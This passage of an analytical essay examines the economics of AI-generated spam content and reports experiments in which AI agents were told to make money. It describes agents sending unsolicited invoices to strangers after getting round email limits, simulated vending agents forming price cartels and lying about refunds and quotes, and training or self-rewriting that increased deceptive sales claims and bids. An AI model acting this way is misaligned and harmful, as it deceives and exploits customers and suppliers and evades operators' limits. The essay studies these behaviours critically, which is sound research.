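With these invented figures, though, good publishers leave only when the share of good impressions falls below 57%, and the real advertising market seems far from that. TAG put AI slop at between 1.3% and 2.4% of programmatic spending on the open web, which mostly means ordinary websites rather than apps or social media. It found practically none on the sites of known publishers, so advertisers can avoid most of it by buying only from them. About one impression in 27 on unknown sites was slop, and an advertiser who stops buying there also stops paying the good publishers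 among them.

In Akerlof's lemons argument, buyers pay the same for good and bad cars because they can't tell them apart. TAG's prices are in one way worse than this argument predicts, because advertisers have scores that lead them to pay more for slop than for better content.

Something similar can happen with readers, who lose time on useless pages. If they land on them often, they may stop clicking on unfamiliar sites. Length and polish used to be some evidence of effort, because padding a page took work. Now good writers need another way to show that a page is worth opening.

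### Two models of information pollution

Two papers by the same pair of economists try to model the whole market, and they reach different conclusions about cheap AI. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, start from the lemons argument and add a platform that decides how prominently to show good and bad content and how much of the bad to remove. Publishers choose what to make, and readers decide whether to check what they read. A publisher's profit on a unit of content is:

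profit = (1 − θ) × ρ × γ − c

Here θ is the platform's share of advertising revenue, ρ is the revenue from each unit of content that the platform promotes, γ is how prominently the platform shows that type of content, and c is the cost of making it.

The market fails in three ways in this model. Publishers don't bear the harm that bad content does to readers and to trust. The platform earns from engagement, so it may profit from promoting bad content too much and removing too little of it. Readers also check too little, because some of the benefit goes to other readers. If one person spots a false kettle tip and reports it, the next thousand visitors benefit but don't pay that person.

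Zhang and Zhang conclude that cheaper AI makes society worse off, but this mostly follows from their assumptions. They define low-quality content as harmful to readers and trust, and they assume that AI can replace people in making it but can only assist them in making good content. The model leaves out content that is crude but better than nothing, such as a rough snow forecast. In their simulation of 100 publishers and 300 readers, low-quality content got 57% of readers' attention when AI was expensive and 95% when it was cheap. The link between AI's cost and welfare was much weaker (a coefficient of 0.17), and the best combination of policies raised welfare by only 2.3%. They chose the simulation's settings themselves rather than estimating them from real platforms.

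The later model allows AI content to be useful. In Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, a consumer who buys something gets:

U = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

In this formula, q is the quality of the item, θ is now how much the consumer cares about quality, and p is the price. D is the total amount of AI content on the market, β is how much clutter bothers people, and η is a scale factor. AI content costs 5% as much to make as human work and reaches at most 65% of its quality. The only market failure is congestion, which occurs because publishers ignore the extra searching their output causes for everyone else.

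In Zhang and Zhang's main static calculation, AI raises the share of consumers who buy anything from 14% to 48%, mainly by serving people who couldn't afford human work, and total welfare rises by 261%. When they increase β, which sets how much clutter harms people, welfare rises at first as AI content spreads and then falls. The model can therefore show AI content raising or lowering welfare, depending on how large that harm is. They didn't measure the harm. In their table of settings, they describe the value of β as "calibrated to produce Inverted-U welfare", meaning the rise and fall they report. They also ran an automated search for settings in which some human creators survive, so their result that 18% survive partly reflects that search.

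The form of the clutter penalty is also questionable, because it makes the first few AI pages do the most damage and the ten-thousandth hardly any. If β is 2 and η is 1, the penalty for each consumer rises at a rate of 2 per unit when the first AI content enters the market, but only 0.2 per unit once there are nine units. Congestion on a road usually works the other way round, with little delay until the road is nearly full. Search may be more like the road, since a filter can handle a few bad pages and fail when there are thousands.

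The later model is still more useful for judging the kettle pages, because it separates a page's effect on its reader from its effect on other people's searches. The earlier model starts with pages already classified as good or bad.

### How large the business is

According to DoubleVerify figures reported by Flynn and Fischer, monthly advertising requests from pages the company classes as AI slop rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many slop sites as a year earlier, and traffic to them had quadrupled.

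A page sends a separate request for each advert, so these numbers are much larger than the number of readers. Eight banners that change every ten seconds generate 48 requests a minute. If every slop page worked like that, 834 million requests would represent about 17 million minutes of viewing. Part of the increase could also come from pages with more banners, or from DoubleVerify getting better at spotting slop, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. But the sites, the traffic and the requests all grew several times over, so most of the rise is probably real.

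PPC Land reports that made-for-advertising sites received between 0.4% and 0.6% of ad spending through 2025 and 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to a benchmark run by TAG and the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body. The benchmark's report attributes the increase partly to AI slop. But the number of advertisers contributing data nearly doubled that quarter, from 35 to 66, so some of the change may reflect who took part.

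TAG's estimate for AI slop uses a better method than most figures in this field. The lower bound of 1.3% comes from software that evaluated individual pages, with people verifying the ones it flagged, and covers $14.8 million of spending. The upper bound of 2.4% comes from classifying whole sites and covers $34 million. About 88% of the slop also counted as made for advertising. Exposure ranged from 0.11% of one advertiser's spending to 13.84% of another's.

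Under TAG's definition, slop has little or no value to its audience, and AI-written summaries of sports scores and company earnings don't count. The definition is sensible, but classifying sites and inspecting pages can't show what readers got from the content. The 1.3% is therefore best read as the share of money going to pages that look useless to a careful outsider.

It is also unclear whether advertisers get anything for the money. Integral Ad Science, which sells a tool for avoiding slop, reported that adverts had a 49% higher success rate on pages that weren't slop. According to PPC Land, the benchmark split advertisers into two halves by how much of their money reached good impressions. The better half bought space on 33,000 sites and apps and paid $7.46 per thousand good impressions, while the worse half used 67,000 and paid $19.04. Buying from fewer places may have helped, although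 careful advertisers probably differ in other ways too.

The best-documented single business is Brown Brothers Media, run by three brothers. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report for the technology site Futurism that the company buys established publications, on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, and fills them with AI-generated articles. The reporters counted many thousands of these articles a month across its sites, and also found fake authors and plagiarism. Former insiders told them that the company had fired a large proportion of its writers as it adopted AI. When the reporters began asking questions, the company deleted much of its content.

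Brown Brothers Media said in 2025 that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure that outsiders can't easily verify. At half a cent a view, the rate per visit in the earlier invented networks, that would be $250,000 a month. Some of that income would come from trust that earlier writers built. The previous owners were paid for that trust, but readers who kept visiting out of habit got worse articles and nothing in return. If the trust runs out, part of what looked like profit came from using up an asset that the new articles did nothing to replace.

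### Removal and its effects

Many bulk pages earn almost nothing. The agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts made about ten cents per post, which would have been a heavy loss at AutoBait's cost of $2.24 a page. But a publisher can break even when most of its pages earn nothing. If 5,000 pages cost 5 cents each and 98% of them never get a visitor, the other 100 cover the $250 total by earning $2.50 each.

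Google also removes or demotes bulk content, partly through spam updates, which GSQi compares to patches for spam that the main ranking system missed. The latest update began in September 2026 and took nearly two weeks, longer than the earlier ones that year (Southern, 2026, *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days*). There is more evidence about the previous update, which ran from 18 to 21 August (Google, 2026, *August 2026 spam update*). It reportedly focused on mass-generated AI pages (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*).

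The SEO software company SE Ranking compared results for 100,000 American search phrases just before and after the August update (summarised in Fernandez, 2026, *The August 2026 spam update hit rankings 82% harder*). Of the pages in the top ten, 16.7% fell out of the top 100, compared with 9.2% over a similar period in July. The effect is large, though it rests on a single comparison period. SE Ranking didn't analyse which pages or sites had fallen, so we can't tell from its figures how many were AI-generated or how many deserved to fall.

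GSQi's four cases give some idea of the targets. One site combined template pages with AI text on a sensitive subject and lost its rankings for more than 200,000 queries. The site built from Amazon's data lost its rankings for over 14,000. A third had expanded to more than 250,000 pages, some of which sent visitors to riskier sites. It fell in the rankings or disappeared from them for nearly 25,000 queries. These losses were serious for the owners, but the sites had ranked for all those queries until August and had presumably earned money from them. The consultant looked for sites that had fallen, so the cases don't show how much spam survived. AI-text detectors can also be wrong about whether AI wrote a page.

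The remaining site had 1.5 million pages in Google's index. About 85% of them were template pages, many of which added nothing to what was already on the web, but other sections contained apparently genuine contributions from users. The update lowered the whole site in search results. Demoting a site because most of it is junk probably helps readers on balance, though it also makes the useful pages harder to find.

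Removal discourages spam only if it comes early enough. The $300 network from the opening example earned $900 in its first month, or about $30 a day, so it would have recovered its cost in about ten days. Google's ordinary systems work continuously, but its last three spam updates were weeks or months apart. Suppose a filter catches some networks before they earn anything and misses the rest for a month. A $300 network is then profitable on average unless the filter catches at least two-thirds of such networks. If AI cuts the cost to $30, the filter has to catch about 97%.

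Stricter treatment of new sites may also make old ones more attractive to buy. *Google Search Update* describes a thriving grey market in aged domains since 2024. Publishers can now use money they used to spend on writing to buy domains with established reputations.

A site hit by a Google spam update can recover, but GSQi has found that this usually takes months, even after the owner cleans up the site. An operator with a hundred interchangeable sites can abandon the one that was hit, while the owner of a single legitimate site that Google has misjudged has to wait.

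## What AI agents have done when told to make money

People ran most of the publishing networks described so far, and they had chosen spam as the business before an AI wrote any pages. Researchers have begun to leave that choice to the agent. Some tell it to make money and watch what it does. Others train a model on whatever sells, or remove agents that run out of money and copy the rest. These kinds of experiment need separate treatment because a better instruction might fix bad behaviour that an instruction caused, while training and selection can produce behaviour that nobody asked for.

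### Spam without profit

In the trial mentioned earlier, Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 each, a computer, a bank account, an email address and a way to take card payments, and told them to "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Over 72 hours the agents sent 2,797 emails and invoiced strangers for $12,431. The only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself.

Qwen 3.8 accounted for nearly all of the invoiced money. It had set up a service for checking public software projects, and it sent project owners free reports to try to sell them a deeper audit. When it reached the limit on its outgoing email, it subscribed to another paid mailing service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. It then found that the payment company Stripe itself emails customers when a business issues an invoice. Qwen sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, to people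 who hadn't ordered anything. It considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action".

Grok 4.5 found the same way around its email limit and sent invoices for $81. It was selling rewritten CVs to job seekers, whose addresses it had collected from hiring threads on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. One job seeker complained publicly about getting roughly three emails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it learned what they were doing and voided every invoice.

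The agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent another $360, or more than a dollar per email. If each recipient took ten seconds to delete a message, recipients lost under eight hours in total, worth about $117 at $15 an hour. Most of the waste was therefore the agents' own costs, whereas readers bore most of it in the earlier example of pages that displaced better ones. The invoices could have done more harm. They averaged $247, so a single mistaken payment would probably have exceeded the largest sale in the trial.

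One project owner posted that Qwen's audit was useful. Qwen had given him the audit free in exchange for a mention, so his praise isn't independent. It is still the best sign in the trial that an agent benefited anybody, though Qwen made no money from it.

Not every agent spammed. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to fix companies' web pages within 48 hours, sent 20 messages and got no replies. Almost all the agents spent most of the three days asleep, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. These results come from the firm's own account. It ran each model only once, so we can't tell whether Qwen is more likely than the others to send false invoices or just happened to do so this time. Newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, might behave differently.

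The agents chose email over search spam, possibly because of the deadline. A new page usually takes time to rank, while an email arrives immediately. A three-day trial is therefore a poor test of whether agents left alone for months would build something like the kettle network.

### Shops, a café and fifteen start-ups

Anthropic and Andon Labs began their real-world trials with a vending machine in Anthropic's office. The early mistakes mostly hurt the business. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon's own account, reports that the first agent gave stock away, turned down good deals and hallucinated that it had a body. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters talked a later machine into giving away its entire inventory.

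Giving stock away loses money, but it can still produce a net benefit. If an agent running a vending machine gives a drink that cost $1 to somebody who would have paid $2 for it, the agent loses $1 and the recipient gains $2, for a net gain of $1. If the recipient would have paid only 20 cents, there is a net loss of 80 cents. An agent that can't charge also can't restock, so the gains wouldn't last.

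Vending machines run by AI agents improved quickly. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines with over 500 users and more than $14,000 in total revenue, though it does not give this as profit. By the end of 2025, according to technews, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. Such profit is better evidence of benefit than advertising income would be, because the person who pays for a snack also eats it and can choose not to buy another.

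Larger businesses have gone less well. In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a café in Stockholm and told it to make the place profitable and to be friendly and easygoing. People cooked and served. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that after roughly a month the café had taken in about $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The agent had arranged electricity, permits and staff competently enough, but it had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some of the spending went on setup, so the first month probably makes the café look worse than it is.

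Another agent has run a shop in San Francisco since the same month, and the shop was still losing money in September. Slashdot headlined a visitor's report on it "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". Both businesses pay rent and wages, which a website doesn't. An agent that compared a café with a website on profit alone would have reason to close the café and start publishing pages.

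*Make Me a Million-Bench*, the newest of these trials, let agents invent their own businesses, each with $1,000 of starting capital. The fifteen loss-making businesses spent nearly $300 per sale, and the average sale brought in $69. Andon Labs' published results for each business suggest that sales had little to do with profit over such a short period. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, the largest loss, while Exhibit Volume sold nothing and lost $18.

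The agents had to deliver within 24 hours, as well as follow the rules on refunds and cold outreach mentioned earlier. Easy refunds make a payment better evidence of benefit, since buyers who feel cheated can get their money back. The Bottleneck Labs trial also differed in its models, tools and amount of money, so comparing the two doesn't show that a few rules are enough to stop spam. Following rules may also reduce an agent's sales. GPT-6.2 Astra, which sold nothing, spent only $65 per business on advertising and, according to Faisal, refused to accept websites' terms of service.

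### Refunds and price-fixing in a simulated business

Andon Labs has tested many more models in simulation. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the vending business mentioned earlier, an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the site. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. A second version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents at the same location and lets them email one another.

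Models have become much better at this. In late 2024, technews recounts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 decided that somebody had hacked its account and tried to contact the FBI. The best models now multiply their starting money many times over, and Andon Labs has kept a record of how they behave along the way:

| Models | Dealings with rivals | Dealings with suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Formed price cartels and used control of supplies to dictate prices | Lied about paying refunds |
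| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often | No lies about refunds |
| Claude Fable 5 | Proposed price-fixing | Invented a competing quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | Broke 11 agreements | Invented bids and ignored complaints that called for refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No collusion | Invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |
| GPT-6 Sol | No collusion | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
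| Grok 4.7 | No collusion | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |

The first two rows come from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* and the third from its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In other simulations the company ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The Opus 5 results come from press reports, including TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and a Japanese account by TechFeed. The last three rows come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

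Price-fixing can raise profit while reducing total benefit. Futurism reports that in one simulation, a Claude model organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Suppose water costs the sellers $1 a bottle and they sell 100 bottles a week at $2, but only 70 at $3. The higher price raises their weekly profit from $100 to $140. The 70 remaining buyers pay $70 more in total. The other 30, who would have paid between $2 and $3, lose about 50 cents each by going without, or $15 in total. Buyers are therefore $85 worse off and sellers are $40 better off, so total benefit falls by $45.

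By the same reasoning, breaking an agreement isn't always bad for customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, which was dishonest but made snacks cheaper. Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing about it for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut it. This may have benefited customers more than keeping the agreement would have, but it is still a bad sign about whether the agent can be trusted.

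An agent that lies to a supplier about a rival's quote, or refuses a refund that a customer is owed, is mostly transferring money to itself. These tricks reduce total benefit mainly through how people respond, for example by checking every claim or giving up on trade that would have helped both sides.

It isn't clear that the highest-earning agents make more money because of misconduct. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, but its honesty may not be the reason. Andon Labs found that at its highest setting Opus 4.8 reasoned at much greater length, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and it also underperformed on a separate benchmark. Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers but made only $9,235, less than Opus 5 made. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and won three of four games in the Arena without colluding, though it kept goods it hadn't paid for.

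The models all got the same instruction, to maximise the bank balance, but their behaviour still varied a good deal. The instruction alone therefore can't explain the cartels, and how developers trained each model must also matter. Nobody has published a version of the test that gives the same models a gentler instruction, so we don't know how much of the bad behaviour would remain.

One defense of these models is that they knew nobody was real, and a person who robs a bank in a video game isn't a robber. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs replied that people can reliably tell a game from real life, but nobody has established whether AI models can. The defense also doesn't cover the Qwen invoices, which went to real people. Five days before the Opus 5 results came out, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models in the company's own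 tests. That finding and the Opus 5 results could both be right, because the tests put the model in different situations.

### Training a model on what sells

Unlike an instruction, training on sales changes the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when the training feedback comes only from an audience's choices. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news stories.

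In the sales task, the model read a real product description and wrote competing pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers then each chose the pitch they would buy from. A third model, GPT-4o mini, played the customers using short biographies; one customer was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou used these choices to train the model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained it to produce the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback also trained it to predict what the customers thought of both pitches.

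To measure success, they set each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, politicians or stories. To measure harm, they had GPT-4o check each message for problems such as misrepresentation. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Win rate above 50% | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | +5.93 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
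| Sales, Qwen | +0.52 points | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.87 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.04 points | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.43 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.51 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The paper's abstract gives more dramatic pairs of figures, but the sales pair combines the gain from one training method with the harm from the other, and the elections pair combines a gain by Llama with harms by Qwen. In the matched figures, harm rose in five of the six cases and fell in the sixth.

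The sales result for Llama is weaker than it looks, because most of the increase comes from one low reading before training. El and Zou ran the check for misrepresentation three times. It flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's. The evidence is better in a second version of the experiment, which described customers only by age, sex, income and so on instead of giving them a biography. In that version, Llama's misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every reading after training was higher than every reading before it. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation was clear with both audiences. But with the second audience, disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

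"Disinformation" is used broadly here, since a message counted if it contained numbers that weren't in the source. One post, for example, put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78. This is a real error and could matter in a crisis, but it isn't what most people imagine when they read that disinformation nearly tripled.

The sales prompt included an instruction to keep the pitch "true to the provided description", and the other two prompts included similar instructions to be accurate. After training, Llama or Qwen still sometimes added a selling point that wasn't in the description, such as a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone" when the description hadn't mentioned silicone. So training on choices can outweigh an instruction to be accurate, at least in small models and in a small share of cases.

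El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on 38 people, who compared pitches from the trained and untrained models and picked the one that would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. This is good evidence that the training also made the pitches more persuasive to people.

Unless the check missed a great deal of exaggeration, most of the trained model's gain came from pitches that were more appealing without being false. The check flagged only 2.60% of its pitches. Even if all of those won their comparisons, when half would have won otherwise, they would account for only 1.3 points of the 5.93-point gain. The dishonesty looks more like a by-product of training than the main reason it worked, which suggests that a seller could remove the false claims and keep most of the sales.

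### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt without training, by changing its written instructions. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and timelines. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner from the bids without seeing the profiles. An auditor, also played by GPT-4o, saw everything and marked the false claims. After one session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions before bidding again.

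When the rules didn't mention deception, GPT-5 won 6% of contracts before the rewrite and 48% after it. The share of its sessions with at least one falsehood rose from 94% to 98%, and the share of its turns with one rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the rewrite and between 20% and 44% after it, and all of them deceived more often.

The results of Ying and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that agents learn to deceive because deception wins. Before the rewrite, the agents lied in at least 84% of sessions and lost nearly every contract, so lying can't have been enough to win. After the rewrite, GPT-5 won eight times as often but lied only slightly more often. It probably learned to write better bids in general, some of which contained better lies. In the sessions before any rewriting, explicit permission to deceive raised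 the share with a falsehood by only 4 to 8 percentage points and had no consistent effect on the win rate.

In another version, the researchers told agents to look for honest strategies when rewriting their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract, and about 40% of its turns contained a falsehood, compared with 82% without the guidance. This suggests that agents can win without lying so often. But Gemini and Kimi K2 made more distinct false claims per session with the guidance (over 5, compared with about 3.7), so they seem to have concentrated their false claims in fewer turns.

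The researchers also tried the rewritten instructions in nine scenarios that the agents hadn't seen. Qwen won all nine with instructions written for deceptive bidding and the equivalent of six with instructions written for honest bidding. The researchers take this as evidence that deception transfers more easily to new settings. Nine scenarios are too few to be confident of that, but they may well be right, because "promise whatever the client wants" applies to any contract, while an honest bidder needs to know which of its real strengths matter to each client.

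### Selection without anyone trying

In the experiments so far, agents either tried to win or learned from winning. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied agents that did neither. They set up populations of 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked them to solve arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their written instructions. They had no memory, got no feedback, and didn't know they were in a market or how it paid.

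Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers fined it 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they charged it one unit for every token it wrote (a token is a word or short piece of text) and did not fine it for mistakes. To replace each bankrupt agent, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite its instructions with some random variation. This continued for 25 rounds, and they repeated the process ten times for each market.

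Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined agents for mistakes, and fell to 10% in the one that charged them for tokens. The second market did not reward wrong answers, but the charge pushed agents to stop writing out their working, which helps models get sums right. By the end, agents there had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

The agents became cheap in a way that was no use to the buyer, and dividing the average number of tokens by the share of correct answers shows how wasteful this was:

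| | Round 1 | Final round, fines for mistakes | Final round, charge for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37% | 94% | 10% |
| Tokens per answer | about 310 | 443 | 160 |
| Tokens per correct answer | about 840 | 471 | 1,600 |

Agents in the market that charged by the token ended up using almost twice as many tokens per correct answer as they had at the start, and more than three times as many as agents in the other market. Where each answer cost 100 units, the cost to a customer of getting a correct one rose from about 270 units to 1,000.

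Random rewriting could have caused some of these changes by itself, so Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third set of populations with no payments, replacing two agents at random each round. Accuracy in these populations rose from 38% to 67%, although with ten runs this could have been chance. So the fall to 10% happened despite the rewriting. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single original one.

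This experiment is the closest to a platform where agents must cover their own costs. An operator could test each agent on iLands, find no intent to cheat, and still end up with a population that does poor work because the careful agents ran out of money first. The result depends on buyers paying the same for wrong answers as for right ones. Many real buyers would notice the errors, and the researchers make a similar point about tasks where somebody checks the work. Readers of a free page are less likely to notice, and the advertiser who pays for the page doesn't check its accuracy.

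Conditions in the simulation are also harsher than those most businesses face. An agent using 310 tokens per answer in the second market lost about 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. The average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end. Slower losses, or a small allowance for agents that do good work, would let careful agents survive longer.

### What simulated buyers leave out

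Simulated buyers are useful for studying persuasion, but they never receive what they buy. The customers in *Moloch's Bargain* read two pitches and picked one, so none of them could discover that the watch case wasn't silicone and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users know things from outside the experiment and may punish a seller who makes things up. Simulated customers could therefore make dishonesty look more profitable than it is, or less, since an AI customer that reads every word may be harder to fool than a person scrolling on a phone.

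We can also learn little about benefit from their sales gains because both pitches described the same product, so a customer got the same thing whichever they chose. With the win rate up from 50% to 55.93%, the trained seller took about six more sales in every hundred from the untrained one. If both sellers had trained their models, neither would have gained an advantage, and customers would have faced slightly more false claims. In a real shop, a better pitch can also lead somebody to a product they will enjoy and would otherwise have missed, but the experiment could not detect that.

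The vending simulation has a similar gap. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week, and the simulation scores the agent on its bank balance. A customer who gets no refund appears as a complaint in the agent's inbox, but the simulation doesn't record what that person lost. We can infer that price-fixing hurt the simulated buyers, as in the water example, but only by inventing figures for what they would have paid.

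The bidding experiment comes closer to measuring harm. The private profiles show which bidder could do the job, so the researchers could have counted how often the client hired the worse one. They instead reported wins and lies, which aren't the same as harm because a bidder can exaggerate and still be the best choice.

Of these studies, only the arithmetic market recorded something close to benefit alongside what the agents earned. The buyer of a sum wants a correct answer, and the researchers could check each answer exactly. It is much harder to check a page about kettles or a $25 research report. The real-world trials could at least have asked people whether they benefited, since Bottleneck Labs had the addresses of everybody its agents had emailed and Andon Labs had twelve paying customers.

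## Written tests of genuine value

Asking every customer and reader whether they benefited would be slow, and an agent deciding whether to publish a page can't do it. People who build, test or police agents therefore write rules about which earnings count as genuine value. Some of these rules measure ability and others limit behaviour, so a rule written for one purpose can seem foolish when it is used for the other.

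Four cases help compare the rules. In the honest sale, an agent charges $25 for a sound report that the buyer values at $40 and couldn't have got elsewhere. The useful page carries adverts and answers a question that no other page answers. The redundant page also carries adverts, but it belongs to a network of thousands of pages that reword what searchers would have found anyway. In the fraud, the agent charges $25 for a report with invented sources. Under the definition of value creation used here, only the honest sale and the useful page create value.

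### The Automaton's constitution

Conway Research gives each automaton a constitution of three laws, which the agent may not edit and passes on to any copies of itself. The second law requires the agent to create "genuine value for humans and other agents" and never to "spam, scam, exploit, or extract". Under this law, its only legitimate way to survive is "honest work that others voluntarily pay for". The first law, which takes priority, forbids deceiving people or harming them, including financially. Under it, an agent that is unsure whether an action would cause harm must not act, even if it then runs out of money.

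The redundant page passes the payment clause. An advertiser pays for the space voluntarily, and the page contains no lies, so the work is arguably honest. The clause requires "others" to pay, but they don't have to be the page's readers. The page fails the spam clause if "spam" includes pages made mainly to rank. But the constitution doesn't define the word, and an agent that took it to mean unwanted email would conclude that the page passes. The useful page gets the same payment from the same advertiser, so the payment clause doesn't distinguish between the two pages.

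Conway Research also describes it as "physics" that an agent that stops creating value runs out of computing power and dies. But in the earlier examples, an agent lost money by giving away a useful software fix, while a network made a profit by displacing better pages. The ban on spam is there because the market would reward spam, and it would be unnecessary if spammers went broke on their own.

Read literally, the first law would stop an agent from selling almost anything. An agent that sells a good report may take a sale from a freelancer, which harms a human financially, and it can rarely be sure that it hasn't. Conway Research presumably doesn't intend that, so the agent has to work out for itself which financial harms count.

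COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* makes a broader version of this criticism. Terms such as harm, deception and genuine value take judgement to apply, and any system clever enough to follow the laws can also "construct self-serving interpretations of them". It could even cite a risk of harm under the first law to escape an inconvenient duty under the second. The pressure to do so rises as the agent runs out of money. Conway Research's description of an agent with a critically low balance includes the phrase "Seeking any path to revenue". COAI Research wants outsiders to monitor such agents, limit what they can do and approve anything irreversible.

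The need for judgement isn't a decisive objection by itself. Laws and contracts are full of words such as "reasonable", and they work tolerably well because a judge with nothing to gain applies them. An automaton, however, judges its own case, and its verdict may determine whether it can afford another week of computing. COAI Research offers an argument and didn't test running automatons, so we don't know how often they bend their laws. But in the Bottleneck Labs trial, Qwen decided that invoicing strangers was legitimate even though it had much less at stake.

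### Forecasting questions that exclude luck

Forecasters need a definition of earning that lets them settle bets. One example is *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. The AI must start with an internet connection, at most $100, and instructions about as vague as "go and earn money". The income must come from transactions with another party, but not from financial trading, betting or anything else where someone could launch many agents and have a few get rich by chance. A later clarification requires the transaction to be voluntary, which excludes theft, and allows the AI to hire people.

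The arithmetic behind the exclusion of gambling is simple. An agent that keeps betting its $100 at fair odds has a 1 in 101 chance of reaching $10,100 before it goes broke. If somebody runs n such agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (100/101)ⁿ

The chance that at least one agent wins is about 63% for 100 agents and 99% for 500. The operator only breaks even on average, and no agent needs any skill, but a winning agent would still appear to have passed the test.

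Making $10,000 from redundant pages is harder than getting lucky, and an agent that has done it could probably do it again. The question's author wanted to know what an AI can do, and so had good reason to exclude luck but little reason to exclude spam. The same criteria work badly as a definition of value. They reject some useful work, such as trading that lets an airline fix the price of next year's fuel, and they accept the redundant pages. It is also unclear whether they exclude fraud, since the buyer of a fake report pays willingly.

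Luck and spam are also harder to separate than the question suggests. Publishing is now so cheap that someone could launch a thousand sites, wait for a quirk in the rankings to make one very profitable, and present the agent behind it as a success. That shouldn't count by the author's own reasoning. Averaging the earnings of every agent the operator started would be a better test because it accounts for both lucky gamblers and lucky publishers, but a network of redundant pages that reliably made money would still pass.

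Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* turns Suleyman's test into a forecast. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave the AI a 16.3% chance of succeeding before 2030. The AI must use a retail platform, which rules out income from trading or advertising. But it could still pass by selling a redundant product, such as a kettle identical to 400 others, and taking its customers from the other sellers.

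### Google's test of purpose

Before 2024, Google had a simpler rule for deciding which pages to demote. It was about automatically generated content, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*. In April 2022 a Google representative still described machine-written text as a violation. Language models made this rule hard to apply, because a little human editing could disguise the text's origin. The rule would also have caught useful automated pages. In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google replaced it with a policy that covers pages made by software, people or both.

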